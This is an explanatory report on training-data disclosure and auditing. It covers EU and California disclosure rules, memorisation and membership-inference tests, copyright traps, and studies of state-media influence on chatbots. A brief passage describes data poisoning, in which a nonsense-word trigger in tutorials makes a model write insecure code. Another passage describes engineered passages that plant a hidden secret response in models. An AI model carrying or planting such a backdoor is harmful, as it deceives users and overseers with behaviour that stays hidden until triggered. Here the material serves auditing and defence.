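# What outside auditors can detect at each level of training data disclosure

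## What is an auditor looking for in training data?

Training data is the text, images, audio and video from which an AI model learns. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word (a *token*) across trillions of tokens of text. That text partly determines what the model knows, which passages it can recite and how its answers are biased. Developers rarely let outsiders look at it. Some disclose nothing, some publish a short summary of their sources, and a few research groups release everything. An *outside auditor* is anyone who examines a model or its data without working for the developer: a regulator, researcher, journalist, copyright holder or court-appointed expert. What an auditor can find out depends on how much the developer discloses and on what the auditor wants to establish.

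### From web pages to a trained model

Most of the text comes from the web. Most web-scale datasets draw on Common Crawl, a free public archive released in dated snapshots, which *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes as an 18-year crawl of more than 250 billion pages. The larger companies also run their own crawlers, programs that visit websites and copy the pages. Other sources are harder for an outsider to see. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets, material licensed from rightsholders, private datasets from other third parties, pages from the company's crawler, chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, synthetic data (text and images generated by AI models) and "acquired physical texts". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists similar sources, plus data that experienced professionals created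 to represent office work. Both companies report more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

The largest companies describe what happens next only in outline. Anthropic gives the cleaning and filtering one sentence in the system card, or release report, for its later model Claude Fable 5.1. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, describes each step in building its open model Olmo 3 and gives the numbers (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filters removed spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages without English text, which left 38.8 billion documents. Of these, 67% were exact copies. After removing them, the team searched for near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and removed another 23% of the remaining documents.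 That left 9.7 billion, which software sorted by topic and scored for quality.

The team then drew a final training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from that data, repeating the best-scoring web documents up to seven times and leaving out many of the worst. Web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76% of the mix, academic PDFs almost 14%, computer code about 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together 0.04%. This process is typical. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence for a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, with blocked domains, a language filter, removal of duplicates, and then quality filters that are themselves AI models.

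Training also happens in stages. *Pretraining* uses the bulk data and most of the computing power. *Post-training* shapes the model's behaviour with much smaller, chosen datasets, such as examples of good answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and exercises that a program can mark. Olmo 3 has a stage in between that uses 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic. Small datasets can have large effects. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer material out of pretraining partly because it tends to affect test results disproportionately. An auditor who reads only the pretraining data may therefore miss the data that most shaped the model's behaviour.

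### The ladder of disclosure

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures by what the developer has to produce: documentation about the data, yes-or-no answers on whether a given item is in it, a subset of the data, or all of it. The documentation level needs to be split, because a description that mentions "news sites" and a list that names each site allow very different checks. That gives five levels, with the yes-or-no service, or *inclusion check*, as a narrow form of access that a developer could offer alongside any of them. The table shows what an auditor asking about one newspaper would learn in each case.

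| Level | What the developer provides | What the auditor learns about the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Nothing beyond the model itself | Only what the model's answers give away |
| Category summary | Kinds of sources, such as "news sites" or "licensed data" | That newspapers in general are among the sources |
| Domain list | Names of the websites that the developer copied | Whether the paper's own website is among them |
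| Document sample | Individual documents, drawn at random or by a stated rule | The paper's articles, if any fall into the sample |
| Full access | The complete dataset, usually under confidentiality rules | Every article, including copies on other sites |
| Inclusion check | A yes or no for each work or website that the auditor submits | Whether an article that the auditor already has is in the data |

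Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU fill in a standard form, the *EU template*, for their public summary. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) goes through its sections one by one. The Anthropic and OpenAI summaries above follow the template, and both are category summaries.

Shen and colleagues match each audit goal with the least disclosure that would serve it. For a writer who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on a certain book, they choose the inclusion check, which gives a yes-or-no answer about a single document. To judge whether a dataset represents a population fairly, an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset, and even many inclusion checks would not be a convenient substitute. A US bill, the TRAIN Act, would create something close to an inclusion check.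 According to the law firm AGG's *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*, copyright owners could compel AI companies to confirm or deny that they had trained on a work without authorization.

### The harms

*Institutional influence* is the effect that powerful bodies have on a model by putting text into its training data or keeping text out. A state that controls its newspapers is the clearest example. In China, the Publicity Department of the Communist Party scripts articles that party and commercial newspapers then print. Other websites copy the articles, crawlers collect the copies, and a chatbot may repeat the official line with no sign of where it came from. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced this route in *State media control influences large language models* and point out that it requires no intention to influence AI. Censorship adds to the effect by removing critical text that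 crawlers would otherwise have found. Smaller languages are especially exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study based on 118 million state media articles, puts the state media share of Uyghur web data at 17.8%.

In *poisoning*, an attacker deliberately places material where a developer will collect it, to make the model behave as the attacker wants. For example, someone might publish programming tutorials in which a certain nonsense word always accompanies code with a security hole. A model trained on them may write sound code until the nonsense word appears in a request. A hidden behaviour with a trigger like this is called a *backdoor*. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few data points can be enough to plant one.

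The third harm is unlicensed use of copyrighted work. For example, a developer may copy a pirate site that carries a novel and train a model on the book without the author's permission or knowledge. Authors usually cannot find out. In *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), the Office of Senator Peter Welch says the reason for the bill is that copyright owners have no reliable way to confirm such use. Whether this kind of training breaks the law is disputed, but the auditor's task is only to establish whether it happened.

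Audits of public datasets have found two other kinds of harmful material, illegal images and personal data, and developers screen for both. OpenAI mentions hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Ettinger and colleagues discarded 4.9% of the academic PDFs then in their collection because those files contained the kind of private details found in a bank statement.

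### Three meanings of "detect"

An auditor who says they detected state media or a pirated novel may mean that the material is in a dataset, that the developer trained this particular model on it, or that it changed what the model does. Evidence for one does not establish the others, and Waight and colleagues needed a different study for each.

To show that training data contains text from the Chinese state, researchers compared state articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open dataset derived from Common Crawl. The state articles included about 530,000 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that carries officially approved content. More than 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64% of the total, shared long runs of words with the state articles. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention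 certain political leaders or institutions. This is good evidence about CulturaX, but it does not establish that OpenAI or Anthropic trained on the same pages, since each company applies its own filters. At the Allen Institute, for example, fewer than a third of the web documents in the cleaned pool reached the final mix.

The researchers could not read the commercial models' training data, so they tested for *memorisation*, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training text word for word. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases distinctive of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it supplied the rest. Versions of GPT and Claude completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from CulturaX. The result links the text to particular models but does not show which website or dataset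 it came through.

Neither result shows that the text had any effect. To test that, the team took Llama 2 13b, a model that anyone can download and train further, and continued its pretraining on scripted news. After only 6,400 articles, the altered model produced the answer more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time when asked about China in Chinese. Unscripted state media and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called it a democracy.

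The experiment shows that such text can shift a model. It is less certain how far it has shifted commercial models, because nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment imitates their training. The behaviour of those models is consistent with such a shift. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in both languages, human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports that, across 38 countries, the less open a country's media, the more GPT-5.5's answers in its language favour those in power. That is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues base their case on all the studies together.

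Whether an auditor looks for the presence of material in the data or its effect on the model depends on the harm. A novelist needs to show that the developer used their book, whether or not it changed how the model writes. Finding state media in the data means little, because almost any large crawl will contain some, so an auditor needs to show that it affected the model. Shen and colleagues note that developers can offset a skewed dataset by giving some documents more weight, so flawed data need not produce a flawed model. For poisoning, an auditor wants to find the material before anyone sees its effect, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

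### False alarms, misses and the problem of absence

Memorisation tests can produce *false alarms*, where they flag text that was not in the training data, and *misses*, where they fail to flag text that was. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models produced, word for word, passages that were not in their training data. This can happen when a phrase is common enough to guess. Waight and colleagues checked for this and found their state phrases harder to predict than the common ones, so guessing does not explain the result. Misses happen because a model can memorise a text without ever reciting it, and even determined attempts at extraction recover only part of what a model trained on. GPT and Claude failed to complete more than nine in ten of the phrases, but those phrases may well have been in their training data too.

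False alarms matter most when what the auditor is looking for is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 articles, and the developer trained on 100 of them. A test that catches 60% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest gives 60 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so most of the articles it flags were not used in training.

An auditor can prove that a text was in the training data by finding one clear match, but can't quite prove that it was absent, however many searches fail. Shen and colleagues observe that people can test whether a model will reveal their personal details, but cannot verify in this way that the developer never used them. If an inclusion check returns "no", the auditor has to trust the developer, because verifying the answer requires the data itself. The answer also depends on what counts as a match, which is unclear for short or much-repeated passages.

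Ordinary processing can also mislead an auditor. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical documents, they kept the one with the latest crawl date, regardless of source. A newspaper's website can therefore drop out of a dataset while its article stays in under the address of a site that copied it, and an auditor who searches by address will miss it. A copyright holder can solve this problem by searching the full text, because they have the article. Someone checking for poison usually does not know what the attacker wrote, so an empty search result is much weaker evidence that the dataset contains none.

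## What do the rules in force make developers disclose?

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. The EU's AI Act has applied this duty to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has been in force since January 2026. Under both, developers describe their sources in general terms, and the EU also requires a partial list of websites. Neither law lets outsiders look up a particular book or article. EU officials can demand more detail, which they receive in confidence.

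### The EU template, field by field

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, every *provider*, meaning a company or body that develops a model and places it on the market, must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. This applies even if the provider gives the model away under an open-source licence. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary. The summary covers all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training, but not text that a model looks up while answering a question.

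The form begins with the provider, the model and the size of the training data. For each *modality*, or kind of content, the provider ticks one of three size bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The bands are so wide that Olmo 3's final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens falls in the same text band as a model trained on a thousandth as much. Providers also describe the types of content and the languages, and give the latest date of collection. They need to report national or regional characteristics only where that information is relevant and readily available, although this field would help most in detecting state influence. They don't have to state how much each source contributed, so an auditor cannot tell whether newspapers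 supplied 1% of the text or 30%.

**Public datasets.** A dataset is public if a third party compiled it and anyone can download it for free. Providers must name and link to a public dataset only if it is "large", meaning it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that modality used in training, measured after filtering. At most 33 datasets per modality can therefore qualify, and in practice the number will be much smaller. If Common Crawl supplies 90% of a provider's public text, for example, at most three others can qualify.

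The threshold also rises with the size of the corpus. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text has to name a dataset only if it exceeds 300 billion tokens. A collection of two million books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, would fall below that, so the provider would cover it in a general description of its smaller public datasets. Public datasets for post-training will rarely reach 3% either, even though they influence the model's behaviour.

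Because the Commission counts Common Crawl snapshots as public datasets, providers of many models don't have to list most of the websites they used. The form's section on web crawling excludes anything that belongs under public datasets, so a provider that gets its web pages from Common Crawl only has to name the archive and explain in general how it selected pages. A company with the same data mix as Olmo 3 could account for about three-quarters of its text this way. An auditor can download the same snapshots and see which sites are in them, but not which pages the provider kept.

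**Licensed and private data.** For data licensed from rightsholders, the provider answers yes or no and ticks the modalities. The Commission asks for so little because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. But if a state news agency licensed its archive to a provider, the public would see only a "yes" and a tick beside "text". The provider must name private datasets from other third parties, such as data brokers, only if their use is already publicly known. Otherwise it describes their content in general terms, including whether it is personal or copyrighted.

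**Crawled websites.** Providers must be much more specific about pages that they crawled or paid others to crawl. They must name their crawlers and give the purpose, the period of collection and the types of site. They must also explain how the crawlers treated paywalls and robots.txt, the file in which a website states which crawlers may visit. Finally, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. The list gives domains in the form "example.com", without the pages or the amounts, so a writer who publishes on a large blogging platform would find only the platform's name.

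Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5% of the domains they crawled or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. The 1,000 limit applies to firms that crawled more than 20,000 domains, so a start-up that had crawled five million would list 0.02% of them.

**User data, synthetic data and other sources.** Providers state whether they trained on conversations with their AI models and on data from their other services, and name those services. They also name any models on the market that generated synthetic data for training. They describe any other models they used to generate it, such as their own unreleased ones, including those models' training data where rightsholders need to know. The Commission included this requirement so that a provider could not avoid disclosing a source by passing it through another model first. Captions and other labels that an AI model adds to existing data do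 not count as synthetic. A final category covers offline sources, such as books the provider has scanned, and examples written or labelled by people.

**Processing.** EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, and providers must describe how they respected these opt-outs. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. The digital policy group Open Future objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) that one stock sentence about "state-of-the-art filtering" would satisfy this requirement. The objection seems fair, because the Commission does not ask for filter names, error rates or the amount removed. The form has no field about data poisoning.

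### The dispute over the 10%

The form tells providers to list the top 10% of domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". It does not make clear whether this means 10% of the sites for each modality, such as text or images, or 10% of all sites together. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported two weeks after the form's publication that the Commission was preparing further guidance. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that "size" could also mean file size, number of tokens or something else.

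The choice can change most of the list. Suppose a provider has crawled 90,000 sites for text and 10,000 others for images. If it counts each modality separately, it lists 9,000 text sites and 1,000 image sites. If it counts them together, it lists 10,000 sites, and which ones depends on the measure. Images take up far more storage than text, so if sites are ranked by file size, image sites could fill the whole list and leave out a newspaper that supplied millions of articles. Open Future is concerned about the opposite case, in which text sites crowd out the most important image and video sources.

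The word "representative" presumably rules out a list as lopsided as that, but the European Commission did not define it, and its published FAQ refers only to "the top 10% of all domains", which does not clarify the term. Before the template came out, Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation had proposed a clearer rule, a list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality, with weights showing how much each site supplied. Without such a rule, an auditor cannot safely compare two providers' lists before finding out how each provider counted.

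### Requests, deadlines and fines

A website owner whose site is not on the list can ask the provider about it. The European Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped and used protected content from a particular domain, but a provider can refuse without breaching the template. The recommendation also covers only works that rightsholders have made available on specific domains, so it is little help to a novelist whose book reached the provider through a pirate site.

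The obligations take effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers must publish a summary by the day they place a new model on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, can act against breaches |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have published summaries for models released before August 2025 |

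A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If it trains a model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. For older models, it can leave gaps where the information no longer exists or would take disproportionate effort to retrieve, as long as it identifies and justifies the gaps.

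When a provider builds a new version on a model that is already on the market, the new summary may cover only the additional data and link to the original model's summary. If the original came out before August 2025, its summary may not exist until August 2027. An auditor looking at a version released in 2026 might therefore find nothing about most of its training data. Open Future warned early on that companies might present new releases as updates to gain time.

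The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but "without performing a work-by-work assessment", and it will not check whether specific content was in the training data. The Commission directs authors with a dispute to mediation or the courts. WilmerHale notes that the AI Office can still act on complaints and on alerts from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. An author who suspects that a summary is wrong can therefore report it.

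### What officials can demand in confidence

Officials can see more than the public can. Article 53(1)(a) requires providers to write technical documentation and, as the European Commission explains, give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the required contents, which include the type of data, where it came from, how the provider acquired, selected, cleaned and filtered it, and the number of data points. The public sees a size band instead of that number, and may see only one sentence about filtering. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models are among the most advanced, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

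Article 91 goes further. The Commission may request the documentation or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether a provider complies with the Act, according to the text in RGPD's *Power to request documentation and information*. That looks broad enough to cover a full list of crawled domains, or the licence contracts that a provider reports by answering "yes" in the public form. It is less clear whether it would cover the dataset itself, because a request has to help assess compliance and the Commission has already ruled out searching for particular works. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to make a request on its behalf, which gives outside experts an indirect way to obtain information.

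Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model, mainly when documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it suspects a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. This would allow much better tests for memorisation or suspicious behaviour than a member of the public could run through a chatbot, but the article does not mention training data.

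### Did the Digital Omnibus change any of this?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), a law intended to simplify it. The amendments did not change Articles 53, 91 or 92, Annex XI, or the fines for model providers. The law firm Steptoe also concludes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the duties for general-purpose models continue without suspension or delay. The one change in this area concerns the code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments that helps providers show that they comply. The Commission now publishes an assessment of the code and can no longer give it formal legal approval.

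The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, the products that companies build on models. GPT-6 Astra is a model, for example, and ChatGPT is a system. Where one company makes both, the AI Office now supervises the system. It may enter the company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also use Article 74(12) of the AI Act, which gives authorities access to the training datasets of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants.

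EU law therefore provides a way to obtain a complete dataset, but only for a narrow class of products. The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and a general-purpose chatbot will not usually count as high-risk. The AI Office also could not use these inspection powers to check the public summary of a general-purpose model, because it has them only for supervising AI systems, not models.

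### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that is available to Californians to post documentation about their training data on their own websites. The documentation has no official form, but it must include a "high-level summary of the datasets used" that addresses twelve topics (quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). The law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones, and has no exemption for small companies. It exempts certain systems for security, aircraft operation and national defence. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the twelve topics, and the table lists them beside the nearest EU requirement.

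| Topic in AB 2013 | Nearest requirement in the EU template |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets and top crawled domains; no names of licensors |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None |
| Number of data points, with ranges allowed | One of three size bands per modality |
| Types of data | Types of content per modality |
| Whether the data includes protected works or is all in the public domain | No separate question; may appear in descriptions of datasets |
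| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes or no for commercial licences; separate question on other private datasets |
| Whether the data includes personal information | Questions on user data; may appear in descriptions of datasets |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information | None |
| Cleaning and processing, and the reasons for it | Measures on copyright opt-outs and illegal content only |
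| Period of collection, and whether it continues | Period for the provider's own crawling; latest date for the data as a whole |
| When the developer first used the data | None |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes or no, plus the models that generated it |

As written, California's law covers more than the EU's, particularly on copyright. It requires developers to address directly whether their datasets contain protected works, while an EU summary may leave readers to infer this. But the EU, unlike California, requires a list of websites, which is the only part of either law that could tell the owner of a particular site something definite. California's required topic of "sources or owners" could in principle lead developers to name them, but OpenAI and xAI have answered with broad groups such as public internet data, and the law does not specify how much detail is enough.

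AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. According to Popular AI, a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement, and the state's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance. AB 2013 also does not require an equivalent of the EU's technical documentation, which an official could compare with what the developer has published.

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025, three days before it took effect, as the law firm Goodwin (2026) reported. It argues that the law unconstitutionally compels it to speak, is too vague, and would force it to give up trade secrets. On 4 March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bernal treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection, and found that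 xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling does not mean that the law is constitutional. As the lawyer Jason Loring pointed out in a commentary, Loring (2026), the court decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and developers must comply in the meantime. A broad ruling for xAI could also make it harder for other US states to require more detailed disclosure.

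### Proposals that go further

Several proposals would extend disclosure to individual works. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI that calls for itemised lists of the protected works used in training. It also calls for a legal presumption that a provider used a work if the provider has not met its transparency duties. The resolution is not binding, and a change in the law would have to start with a proposal from the Commission. In France, senators introduced a bill in December 2025 that would create a similar presumption. If an author showed evidence that made the use of a work plausible, the provider would have to prove that it had not used the work. Shifting the burden of proof to the party that holds the data would help authors even if the dataset stayed secret.

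In the United Kingdom, the House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to add a transparency duty to what became the Data (Use and Access) Act. The House of Commons removed it each time, and the final Act requires the government only to report on the subject. Legislators in New York have proposed a law similar to California's.

The TRAIN Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let copyright owners use subpoenas to request information about training data. If a developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work in question. Another Senate bill, the CLEAR Act of February 2026, would require developers to notify the US Copyright Office of the copyrighted works in their training data. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

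## What can an auditor find with no disclosure, by testing the model?

When a developer discloses nothing, how much an auditor can learn by testing the model depends on the kind of access. In a chatbot, the auditor sees only finished answers. Some companies also offer an interface for programmers that shows the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. With an *open-weight* model, such as Meta's Llama, anyone can download the *weights*, the numbers set during training, and calculate the probability of any text. The most precise tests need the weights, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release for their leading models.

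### Books that a model can recite

Waight and colleagues tested GPT and Claude for memorisation by giving each model one chance to complete each phrase. This is a crude measure because chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, so a model may recite a passage on only one attempt in five.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculated the odds instead. They cut a passage of 100 tokens out of a book and worked out how likely the model was, given the first 50, to continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens:

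p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly, so p is only about 0.5% even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, or one recitation in 1,000 attempts, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through the book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*.

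To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, which Llama 3.1 could not have memorised because its training data ends in July 2024. In one of them, *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. From a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, it could recite only famous quotations, such as lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which it had probably learned from other sources. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that the text was in the training data, though the developer may have copied it from somewhere other than the book.

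Researchers tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. It produced a near-perfect copy of the Harry Potter book when given only the first few words. An auditor could miss this by looking only at the average across Books3, because the model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in the whole collection.

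The test also works on models whose developers have not disclosed their training data. DeepSeek V1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all gave high probabilities to passages unique to particular books. Cooper and colleagues concluded that the developers had trained all three models on at least parts of some books that are also in Books3.

A negative result is much weaker evidence. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over Llama. Yet the test found less than 0.4% of the novel in any model. Models trained on the same collection can also memorise very different amounts of the same book. At a probability threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the Harry Potter book, the older Llama 1 65B 25%, and Pythia 12B 0.4%. An auditor with access only to Pythia would have found almost no sign of the book, even though it was certainly in the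 training data.

Tests that check a single answer miss even more. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), Llama 2 70B's answers matched 7% of the passages from *The Great Gatsby* when the model always chose the most likely next token. Calculating the probabilities raised the figure to 21%.

Auditors of commercial models usually have only the models' answers to work with, but these can still reveal a lot about the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports thousands of near-verbatim words of the same Harry Potter book from each of four commercial models. The longest continuous block was 9,070 words in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6,658 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 6,337 in Grok 3 and 821 in GPT-4.1. An auditor can't tell from these figures which company used the book most, because developers also differ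 in how strictly they stop their models from reciting. Grok 3 reproduced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that is about 3,700 words. The models also wrote many passages that reused a book's plot and characters in new wording. An auditor should not count those as evidence of training on the book, since a model could have picked up the plot from reviews and summaries.

A German court accepted evidence of this kind in November 2025, in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, complained that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular training texts. The Munich I Regional Court compared the lyrics with the answers and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the models contained copies of the lyrics, that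 the EU exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies, and that the answers also infringed copyright. The reasoning mainly helps the owners of famous works, which models are more likely to memorise because so many websites repeat them. Kadrey could not have brought such a case over *Sandman Slim*, because the models reproduce almost none of it.

### Membership inference and the missing comparison

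If a model cannot recite a text, an auditor can still look for signs that the model trained on it. Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so it should predict a document it trained on slightly better than a similar one it did not. *Membership inference* is a statistical test for this difference.

In one common version, the auditor runs the document through the model and records the probability the model gives each token that actually comes next. Any model can predict "the" after "one of", so the auditor keeps only the least predictable tokens, perhaps the fifth with the lowest probabilities. These tend to be names, figures and unusual turns of phrase. If the model gives even these a fairly high probability, the document gets a high score, and above a certain threshold the auditor concludes that the developer trained on it. A newspaper with thousands of articles can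 compare their average score with that of similar articles it has never published, and check whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

The threshold is hard to choose because a document the model never trained on can still score highly if it is formulaic, quotes well-known text, or describes an event that hundreds of other pages also describe. To know the test's false positive rate, the auditor needs to know how similar documents score on a model that never trained on them. The ideal comparison is the same model trained again without the document, but only the developer could do that, and for a large model it would be extremely expensive.

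Outsiders use substitute comparison texts, and these can mislead. Suppose a newspaper has no unpublished articles, so it compares its 2023 reports with reports it published after the model's training data ends. The newer reports mention people and events that the model has never encountered, so the model will predict them less accurately even if the developer used neither set. This difference would come from the age of the articles but would look like evidence of copying.

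Memorisation tests largely avoid this problem because the gap is so wide. The passages from *Great Big Beautiful Life* fell at least a trillion times below the threshold that Cooper and colleagues used. In membership inference, however, the scores of used and unused documents overlap. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such tests did barely better than guessing on large language models. It adds that many of the tests need the model's weights or detailed probabilities, and that none can guarantee a rate of false detections. A high score may justify asking the developer questions, but it would be weak evidence in court.

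### Marks planted before the crawl

Copyright holders can avoid the need for a comparison model if they plant a *copyright trap* before the developer collects its training data. A copyright trap is an invented passage, found nowhere else, that the owner hides in a web page or book. If a model later completes the passage, the developer must have trained on a copy. This is a memorisation test in which the invented passage rules out other explanations.

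Traps of this kind have weaknesses. The owner usually has to repeat the passage many times before a model will memorise it, and developers remove repeated text. They can also stop a model from reciting its training data word for word, which hides the evidence. Bouaziz and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, therefore designed a mark that never appears in the data at all:

1. The owner draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random from the model's vocabulary. In the main comparison, the prompt was 256 tokens long and the response was a single token.
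2. Using a model of their own, the owner writes passages that push a model's weights in the same direction as training on the secret itself would. The researchers made 64 passages for each secret, and these shared no sequence of tokens with it.
3. The owner scatters copies of the passages through the text that they publish.
4. Once a suspect model is available, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether the secret response is among the likeliest next tokens.

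Because the owner chose the response at random, a model that never trained on the passages would favour it only by chance. The owner can therefore calculate the probability of a false alarm, which isn't possible with any membership inference test. The vocabulary in the experiment had 49,136 tokens, so the chance that the right one is among the model's top 20 is 20 in 49,136, or about one in 2,457. If an owner plants four secrets and finds two of them, the chance of a coincidence is about one in a million. If all four appear, it is about one in 36 trillion.

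The researchers trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and could detect the mark when the passages made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The models did no worse on standard tests. But they were small and trained on only 5 to 10 billion tokens. If a mark needs the same share of a larger corpus, 0.003% of 10 trillion tokens would be 300 million marked tokens, or about 3,000 books. A newspaper group could perhaps publish that much marked text, but a novelist could not. The number needed may be lower in practice, since a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

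Data cleaning may also remove the marks. The optimised passages are strings of unrelated words, which quality filters like those the Allen Institute used on Olmo 3 might well reject. The researchers also repeated the passages, and removing duplicates would delete many of the copies. *DATABench* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine auditing methods, including membership inference and planted marks, and found that none reliably withstood deliberate attempts to hide or fake the use of a dataset.

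The most basic limit is that a mark works only if it is in the text before the developer copies it, so it cannot help with a novel that has been on pirate sites for ten years. A mark also does not show how the developer got the text. If another website copied the marked page, a positive test would look the same whether the developer had crawled the original or the copy.

### Measuring the influence of state media

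A copyright holder has the text that they are looking for. An auditor of institutional influence is looking for an effect spread over millions of documents, most of them unremarkable on their own. Waight and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, combined six studies, three of which needed more than a commercial model to test:

| Study | What the researchers did | What they needed besides a model's answers |
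|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked for state text in CulturaX | An open dataset and a collection of state articles |
| 2 | Had GPT and Claude complete phrases from state media | The same two collections, to choose the phrases |
| 3 | Continued the training of Llama 2 13b on state news | Downloadable weights and the state articles |
| 4 | Compared answers in Chinese and English | Nothing |
| 5 | Repeated the comparison with real users' questions | Public collections of such questions |
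| 6 | Compared answers across 37 countries | An index of press freedom |

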